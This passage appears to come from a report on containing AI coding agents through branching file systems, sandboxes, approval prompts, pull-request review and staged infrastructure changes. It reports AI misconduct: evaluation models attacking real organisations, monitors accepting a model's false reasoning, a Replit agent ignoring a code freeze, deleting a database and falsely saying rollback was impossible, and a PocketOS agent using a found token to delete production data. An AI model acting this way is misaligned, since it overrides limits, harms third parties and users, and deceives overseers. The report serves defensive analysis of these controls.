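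Wang and Zheng describe the commit as atomic, meaning that either all of it happens or none of it does, but they don't mention a log, like the ones databases use, that could finish a half-copied commit after a power failure. The project's documents are also inconsistent about the losing branches. In the paper, a commit invalidates them, but the instructions in Multikernel's *BranchFS* (2026) show a second agent's branch still working after the first has committed. If that second branch could also commit, its copy of the charging code would replace the winner's. Anyone who relies on losing branches being invalidated should test this on their installed version.

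The process half is less advanced. Discarding an attempt's files doesn't stop the programs it started, which can go on acting after the branch is gone. With existing Linux tools, a process can start a child just before the system adds the process to a controlled group, and the child keeps running when the system shuts the group down. The paper proposes a new system call (a request from a program to the kernel), branch(), to set up the files and the process controls in one step. At the time of the paper, branch() was only a design. By the Open Source Summit, Wang and Zheng had a working prototype of three patches to Linux 6.17, which they had not yet submitted to the main Linux project. It could create, commit and abort branches and kill the losing branches, but it didn't yet stop one branch from interfering with another's processes, and it didn't support nesting.

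Other groups are extending the same idea to other kinds of state. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, lets an agent prepare a working session, save a snapshot, try one fix, then restore the session and try another. Databases that can branch would let agents do this with records, but DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) concludes from a purpose-built benchmark that current ones can't handle the way agents branch.

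### What leaves a branch stays out

Neither the paper's version of BranchFS nor the later prototype holds back or reverses network effects. If the tests for the billing fix send a real confirmation email, three branches send three emails, and aborting two of the branches doesn't recall their emails. Parallel attempts can therefore make the outside effects worse even though the files stay clean. Wang and Zheng say that a complete solution would hold external actions until the commit and discard them on an abort, as Speculator did for screen and network output. This was still on their roadmap at the time of the talk. Cordon pairs a private copy of the files with an outbox because isolating the files doesn't hold back outside effects.

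Until the system can hold back network traffic, the safe choice is to block it, which is awkward for programmers. Branch C had to download a new library, and the download couldn't be delayed because its tests needed the library to run.

### Complete mediation

An outbox or a private layer holds only what passes through it, so complete mediation has to cover every route to the outside, including those nobody has thought of. In BranchFS, for example, a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) can point to an absolute path outside the branch. BranchFS follows such a link to the original file, so a write through it could change the real file, and aborting the branch wouldn't undo that change.

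Speculator shows a good way to deal with unknown routes. Programs reach the screen, disk and network through system calls, so Nightingale and colleagues gave speculative processes a separate table of calls and at first set every entry to "block", which was slow but correct. They then allowed calls one at a time, beginning with those that change nothing, such as reading the process's own ID. They allowed file operations only on file systems marked as safe. Shared memory lets processes communicate without a system call for each message, so Speculator blocked processes that could write to it.

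The advantage of this order is that an oversight only slows the system. If the designers had started by allowing every call and then blocked the dangerous ones one by one, an oversight would have let an effect out, quite possibly unnoticed.

### Test models that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had made an oversight of the second kind. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the tests connected to the internet. Some of the models attacked real organisations.

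Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, added a fourth incident. Everyone involved had assumed that the network was closed and that any target a model could reach was fictional. The effects that got out were of very different kinds:

| Model | What took effect | What later work could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | The records, if the company had a backup, but not the disclosure |
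| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database | The public registry removed the package after about an hour, too late for those 15 systems |
| An internal research model | It broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | The organisation could shut out the intruder, but not undo whatever the model had seen |
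| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It changed settings on a real machine and viewed one person's personal information | The settings |

Some details of the Opus 4.6 case come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), which also reports that the model had first tried eight times to leave the task and failed.

Wiping the test machines would not have repaired any of the effects in the right-hand column. The workspaces were disposable, but those effects were on machines that belonged to other people, who could not review or refuse them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

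Nothing at the boundary raised an alarm either. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. That search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and was discovered in August. A mechanism that every connection had to pass through would have recorded each connection and could have blocked them all.

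### Whether the model's judgement could have been enough

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

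Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Researchers reran the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, where Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the testing program was designed to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

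Automated checks would have caught many of the actions, but not reliably. Anthropic tested a classifier from its coding tool that checks each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A separate monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% without it. When the reasoning was included, the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

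Closing a network connection works without having to persuade anyone. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which seems right. It adds that isolation can only be one of several layers, and that Claude should behave properly when the others fail. That also seems right, since OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an environment that really was sealed. Complete mediation can fail because someone leaves a route open or because an agent makes a new one, and checking the configuration helps only with the first.

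### Checking that the workspace is closed

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under its new rules for outside testers, the test environment has no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor watches the model's actions and network traffic and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

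Under the rules, testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, a model may take every sign of the real internet as part of the simulation. The first instruction still applies even if somebody has misconfigured the network.

Some tests need internet access, and for those Anthropic intends to decide with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. The billing agent also needs some access, because it has to download a library from a public registry. Mythos 5 did its damage by publishing to such a registry. The agent's connection therefore has to allow downloads but block publishing, which a rule that allowed or blocked the whole registry couldn't do.

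## Coding agents: approving each action or reviewing the finished change

The agent that repairs the shop's billing program works in a private copy of the files, but somebody still has to decide what it may do outside that copy and whether its fix reaches customers. Coding tools offer two ways to do this. With a permission prompt, the agent pauses before running a command until the user allows it. A pull request collects the finished work so that a reviewer can decide whether to accept it as a whole. Many teams use both, and the same developer often handles both.

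### The prompt before each command

For a long time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before changing a file or running almost any command. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the exceptions were a few safe commands, such as one that only prints text.

An approval prompt shows the command, which is often not enough to judge its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files (some had both problems).

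Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic commissioned a better test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

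The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own code may well do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, though boredom with paid work could explain part of it.

Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allow every command that begins with "python", which covers nearly any program the agent could write.

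Asking for approval more often can therefore make agents less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer fewer actions than it could. The paper didn't test human subjects, but its result fits the testers' decline.

A sandbox makes most approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's version limits the agent to chosen folders and approved network addresses, and lets it run commands within those limits without asking. This cut the number of prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed approval. Both figures come from the companies' own staff and depend on how they configured the sandbox. The remaining prompts all concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so they deserve more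 attention than the average prompt did before.

### One pull request from task to merge

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. A branch is a separate line of changes within it, and a pull request is a request for the project's maintainers to merge a branch into the main version. The reviewer sees the diff, which lists the lines the branch adds and removes. The branch stages the work, the merge promotes it, and a revert undoes the merge by applying the diff backwards as a new change.

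Suppose an engineer at the shop gives the double-charging bug to Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in an isolated sandbox in the cloud.

1. The agent receives a copy of the repository and a restricted credential for exchanging changes with it. The real GitHub token and any signing keys stay outside the sandbox.
2. The agent edits the charging code and runs the tests. For this it needs at most a test key from the payment provider, never the live one.
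3. The agent pushes its branch. A proxy, a program that sits between the sandbox and GitHub, checks the restricted credential and confirms that the push goes to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the push, so the agent never holds that token.
4. The shop's test service runs the full set of tests. It has its own credentials, which should also exclude the live payment key, because nobody has reviewed the code it is about to run.
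5. The engineer reads the diff and asks for a correction. The agent pushes another change by the same route.
6. The engineer approves the pull request and merges it from her own account. The agent has no credential that can merge.

Anthropic's service includes the restricted credential and the proxy. The shop has to set up the rest itself, including a rule that blocks any merge into the main version without an engineer's approval.

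A pull request holds back only the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. If the agent sent customer records to an outside service while testing, the engineer could read every line of the diff and not know. The sandbox and any remaining approval prompts have to control what happens during the run.

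### What a revert leaves behind

Many teams configure their repository so that every merge into the main version triggers a deployment, which builds the program and installs it on the live servers. Merging then changes how the shop treats its customers within minutes. The deployed program holds the live payment key, so by approving the merge, the engineer gives the agent's code access to a credential that the agent itself never had.

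Suppose the fix stops the double charges but accidentally leaves out the delivery fee. The shop takes 60 orders an hour, and the engineer notices after 40 minutes and reverts the pull request. If nobody has edited the same lines since, the revert restores the old source code exactly, and a second deployment puts the old program back on the servers. But 40 customers have already paid too little and have receipts with the wrong total. Those payments need compensation, which the revert doesn't provide. The shop can ask the customers for the difference or absorb the loss.

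A database change can cause worse problems after a revert. If the new version deleted a column it no longer used, the revert restores the code that expects the column but not the data.

The shop can reduce the damage by separating the deployment from the merge. It could require another approval before the deployment starts, or install the new code switched off and turn it on for a few customers first. If one customer in 20 had been on the new code, the same 40 minutes would have produced about two wrong receipts.

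### How agents' pull requests have fared

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, mostly the part from December 2024 to July 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) finds that projects merged 71.48% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in its sample. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the same number of agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones and follows the merged changes for 90 days.

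| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Reverts within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

The overall acceptance rate mostly reflects Codex's pull requests. Projects merged only 51% of the other agents' pull requests. The rates also depend heavily on the sample. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests in its sample, compared with 91.0% of human ones.

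A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejected pull requests by hand and attributed 35.7% of the rejections to clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2% were for process reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the rest had too little evidence to determine the cause.

Review times vary even more. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, plausibly because of their size, while the other agents' waited between one and four hours. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined changes meant to make programs faster and found a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for agents, compared with 2.65 hours for humans. At that speed, a developer could hardly have reviewed the code unless they had read it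 before opening the pull request.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agent pull requests with no recorded review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. Software probably did some of the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63% of the reviewed agent pull requests had only agents as reviewers and 8.08% had only humans.

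Trust in agents seems to build up within a project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), another study of performance fixes, looked at repositories that had merged more than about 91% of their earlier agent pull requests. These repositories merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merged fixes had no third-party review. A pull request in such a repository is still a convenient record of the change, but it does little to hold the change back.

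Kraishan's revert figures may include reverts of somebody else's changes, because they are based on revert-style messages on the file that each pull request changed most. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific merged one, and checked the matches with human annotators and a language model. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed such a fix within 30 days. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

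The two methods rank the agents differently. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes in this one, 5.5% compared with 3.7% for Devin. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* how easily such results change with the statistical assumptions. Fifteen of their 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same repository being related.

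These numbers are a poor basis for choosing an agent, especially since the pull requests date from mid-2025 or earlier and the agents have changed a great deal since then. The numbers also don't include how many faults reviewers caught before merging, which is the most important thing to know when judging review as a gate.

### Many small requests or one large change

Requests that look fine one by one can add up to a mistake, as the $120 refund and the email that promised $210 did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the approval prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

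They tested four displays on 80 people, each of whom decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
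| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the task. The further gain from linking the facts is uncertain, because the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They still decided on one action at a time, so the experiment supports giving reviewers the history but only indirectly supports reviewing large batches.

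Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because they are rarer and more substantial, and a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they approve an agent's actions and review its code. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. So the same person may review a change carefully but approve the commands that produced it without close review. These answers are self-reported, and if anything I would expect people to overstate their care.

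But 55% of the developers in the survey found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis which found that, for every agent, projects merged larger changes less often than smaller ones. Reviewers may have struggled with the size, or the larger changes may have been worse.

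Waiting until the end can also waste work. If an agent misunderstands step 5 of a 30-step task, a review at the end comes after 25 more steps built on the mistake. A check every 10 steps would catch it after five. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model of this trade-off to place checks within tasks given to 48 people. The tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit should shrink as agents make fewer mistakes, because more checks will find nothing.

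Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another wrote rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. People in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter much, so the study is good evidence for individual approval in short tasks but weaker evidence for it over a day of coding.

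A better display may not make reviews more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

None of these experiments tested the same faulty task with both action-by-action approval and review of the finished change, so the comparison remains indirect. Reviewing the finished change seems better if the sandbox has contained the run and the diff is short enough to read. The median Codex pull request, at 63 lines, is probably short enough, but a 495-line one often won't be, and the engineer would do better to ask for it in several parts.

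### Software that approves in a person's place

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A later version extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, handles requests to cross the Codex sandbox's boundary. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of 720 such requests. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

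The two companies give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps the agent from talking it into a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a web page or file away from it. However, the reviewer also lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* sees the exact request, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to find missing information.

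In Claude Code, edits to files inside the project skip this review because developers can inspect them later through version control. Other actions go through two stages unless an existing rule allows them. First, a fast model call gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower call reasons about the same evidence and makes the final decision.

The slower call removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the fast stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

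Keeping false alarms low matters even though a missed deletion usually does more harm than an unnecessary block. At a rate of 8.5%, 10,000 calls would produce 850 false alarms, and people would switch off a reviewer that raised so many. At 0.4% there are 40, and each usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told why the call was blocked and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

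Other tests give different miss rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through instructions hidden in content | 0.7% |

These results can't be used to rank the two products, because the cases differ. OpenAI reports that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because people readily approve requests.

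In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. People find this difficult to judge too, and Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, a far larger share than the 1,053 testers did. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The reviewer seems to be a good replacement for approving actions out of habit, but it is less clear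 that it can replace an attentive engineer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) combines approval with rollback. Its approver works inside a transactional system, which rolls back any command the approver blocks. In principle, the approver can therefore base its decision on what the command did to the files, within the usual limits of rollback.

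### Automated review of pull requests

Reviewing a pull request involves a different balance of errors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI's code reviewer should raise an issue only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. They want comments that maximise

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F.$$

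Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right and would save 60 minutes of repair. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The expected benefit is $0.5 \times 60 - 5 - 0.5 \times 10 = 20$ minutes, so the comment is worth making. A style comment that would save 4 minutes has a negative expected benefit even with a 90% chance of being right, since $0.9 \times 4 - 5 - 0.1 \times 10 = -2.4$.

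OpenAI let its reviewer miss somewhat more problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate for agents' suggestions. Across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The suggestions they didn't adopt aren't all false alarms, because developers may also ignore good ones.

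Automated reviewers also often miss problems. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a blog summary of a research benchmark, describes tests built from human reviewers' comments. Each of four automated reviewers passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%. Some failures reflect a reasonable difference of opinion about the design, but a team that replaced its human reviewers with all four would still lose many of the objections those people raised.

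The absence of comments is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. If the shop merged the billing fix whenever the automated reviewer left no comments, it would be relying on a tool that OpenAI deliberately tuned not to comment on doubtful cases.

An agent that reviews code can also change it. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that a user can ask Codex to fix an issue from its review, and Codex can then push the fix to the same branch if it has permission. If the shop's engineer had already approved the pull request, it would then contain code she had not read. GitHub has a setting that cancels earlier approvals when the branch changes, and a team that lets agents push fixes should turn it on.

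## Infrastructure changes: two deleted databases and the plan-then-apply method

The infrastructure behind the shop's billing program includes the servers it runs on, the database that stores its orders, and the network rules and passwords that connect the two. Hosting companies now own much of this kind of infrastructure. They create or destroy it within seconds when a customer's program sends a request to their API, the interface that takes instructions from programs, and reverting a pull request doesn't restore a deleted database.

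In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted the production (live) databases of two small companies without anyone asking them to. Both companies eventually recovered their data, but one spent a weekend believing that three months of it was lost.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build and host applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies. TechTarget reports that by July 17, his eighth day, Lemkin was complaining that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He had also declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

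The agent then ran a command called "db push" without anyone first reviewing a list of the deletions. It deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Such commands make a database match the structure described in the program's code and delete whatever no longer fits, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

When Lemkin looked into restoring the data, the agent wrongly told him that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin's posts of July 18, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), include both the agent's claim and his discovery that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Neon, which hosted the databases of Replit's users, kept a history of every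 data change, typically for up to seven days. A Replit spokesperson said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that the agent had hallucinated the claim.

The false claim that the data couldn't be restored could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it until the database's history expired, recovery might have become impossible. People should find out what they can restore by trying a restore, preferably before they need one, rather than by asking the agent that caused the damage.

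On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify a production database, although it can read a copy for most apps. Replit also now has full staging for database changes, and Lemkin had nothing similar. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags any database changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves.

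### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.

According to the founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent then looked for another credential and found an API token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete request. Nine seconds later the production volume was gone, apparently along with its backups.

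| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 13 | Another Railway customer deletes the wrong volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replies that the deletion is immediate and permanent, although the same action on Railway's website has a 48-hour recovery window |
| April 24, a Friday | The agent deletes PocketOS's volume. Crane alerts Railway within 10 minutes |
| April 25 | Car rental customers arrive to collect vehicles, and the companies have no record of them. PocketOS goes back to a three-month-old backup. After 30 hours, Railway still can't say whether it can recover the rest |
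| April 26 | Crane reports that Railway has restored the data |
| April 28 | Railway confirms the recovery and says that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too |

Reports of permanent loss, such as Techzine's that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, reflect the situation on April 25. Crane later said that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of learning about the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway also says that the customer has all its data back (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane's agreement is convincing because he had been furious with Railway and had already contacted lawyers.

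The backups had looked lost because Railway's website showed them as deleted by the same request that deleted the volume. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, even if the customer hasn't set up any backups. Neither account makes clear which copy Railway used, but the agent's token couldn't destroy it.

The deletion still had effects after the full recovery. Crane had spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Any bookings they had entered into the three-month-old database by Sunday then presumably had to be merged with the recovered one.

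The customer from April 13 seems to have fared worse. In antjanlaban's (2026) thread, *Postgress volume lost*, the employee did not offer to recover the data from disaster backups or by any other means. A backup that only the hosting company can reach protects well against an agent, but customers can't rely on it if they don't know when the company will use it.

### Staging environments and staged effects

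A staging environment is a second copy of a system, where engineers test changes before making them in production. Despite the name, it doesn't stage effects, so a request sent from it takes effect at once on whatever its credential can reach. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but nothing held its request back.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but an explanation generated afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the action. People also choose the wrong target, as the customer on April 13 did when picking between two volumes.

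Railway did have a way to stage effects. Its website collects changes into a list, shows them as a diff, and applies none of them until the user clicks "deploy". The user can also discard individual changes. For example, when a user turns off the recovery archive for a single server, Railway stages a change that would also delete the stored history, and the user can remove that step before deploying the rest.

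A month after the PocketOS incident, another user reported that Railway's own agent had wiped his production volume (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). An automated support reply said his screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", which meant Railway had never carried it out. The user didn't confirm this. If the reply was correct, Railway's agent made much the same bad decision as the PocketOS agent, but no data was lost because the deletion went through the list of staged changes. The PocketOS agent's request went straight to the API, so Railway's staging lacked complete mediation.

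### Which controls would have changed the outcome

| Control | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Would have prevented the deletion, but only with a separate development database | A token that worked only in staging would have prevented it |
| Holding the deletion for approval | Would probably have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it |
| A delay before destruction | Little help, because the command deleted records inside a database that still existed | Would have shortened the outage from about two days to perhaps minutes |
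| Backups the agent couldn't delete | Saved the data | Saved the data after about two days |

Replit's agent had to change the development database to do its job, and at the time this was also the production database. Restricting the agent's credentials alone therefore couldn't have solved the problem. Separating the two databases was the right first step, and it made narrower credentials possible.

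Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that they can be limited to a workspace, a project or even one environment, but admits that the website didn't make the choice obvious. However, none of these limits restricts which operations a token can perform. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, even a token limited to one environment would have had to cover production, and it could presumably still have deleted the volume. A token that could only change domains couldn't have done so, whatever file it was in.

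Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that standard because an agent can type it too. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message, are better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

Backups need the same separation. Railway already warned in its documentation in February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the warning was still there in August. Railway now recommends keeping separate copies for this case. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes NetApp Volumes backups that are independent of the volume and remain usable after it is deleted. Even those backups need a different credential from the volume, because an agent with a broad enough token could otherwise delete both.

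Not every company will be as lucky as these two. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### Planning a change before making it

Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp, is a common way to stage infrastructure changes. An engineer or an agent describes the infrastructure they want in text files called the configuration. Terraform keeps its own record, called the state, of the objects it manages. The method has five steps, described in HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* and HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*:

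1. Terraform reads the real objects from the hosting company and updates its record.
2. It compares this record with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the real objects match. This list is the plan, and making it changes nothing.
3. The user saves the plan to a file.
4. Somebody reviews it.
5. Terraform applies the saved plan and performs only the changes in it.

The "db push" command that Replit's agent ran also compared the desired structure with the real one and made them match, but it skipped the third and fourth steps.

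Unless the user saves the plan, Terraform may carry out a different plan from the one the reviewer approved. If a user runs the apply command without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one and prompts for a "yes". An agent can type "yes" or add an option that skips the prompt, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains. If the user supplies a saved plan, Terraform doesn't prompt, because it treats supplying the file as approval.

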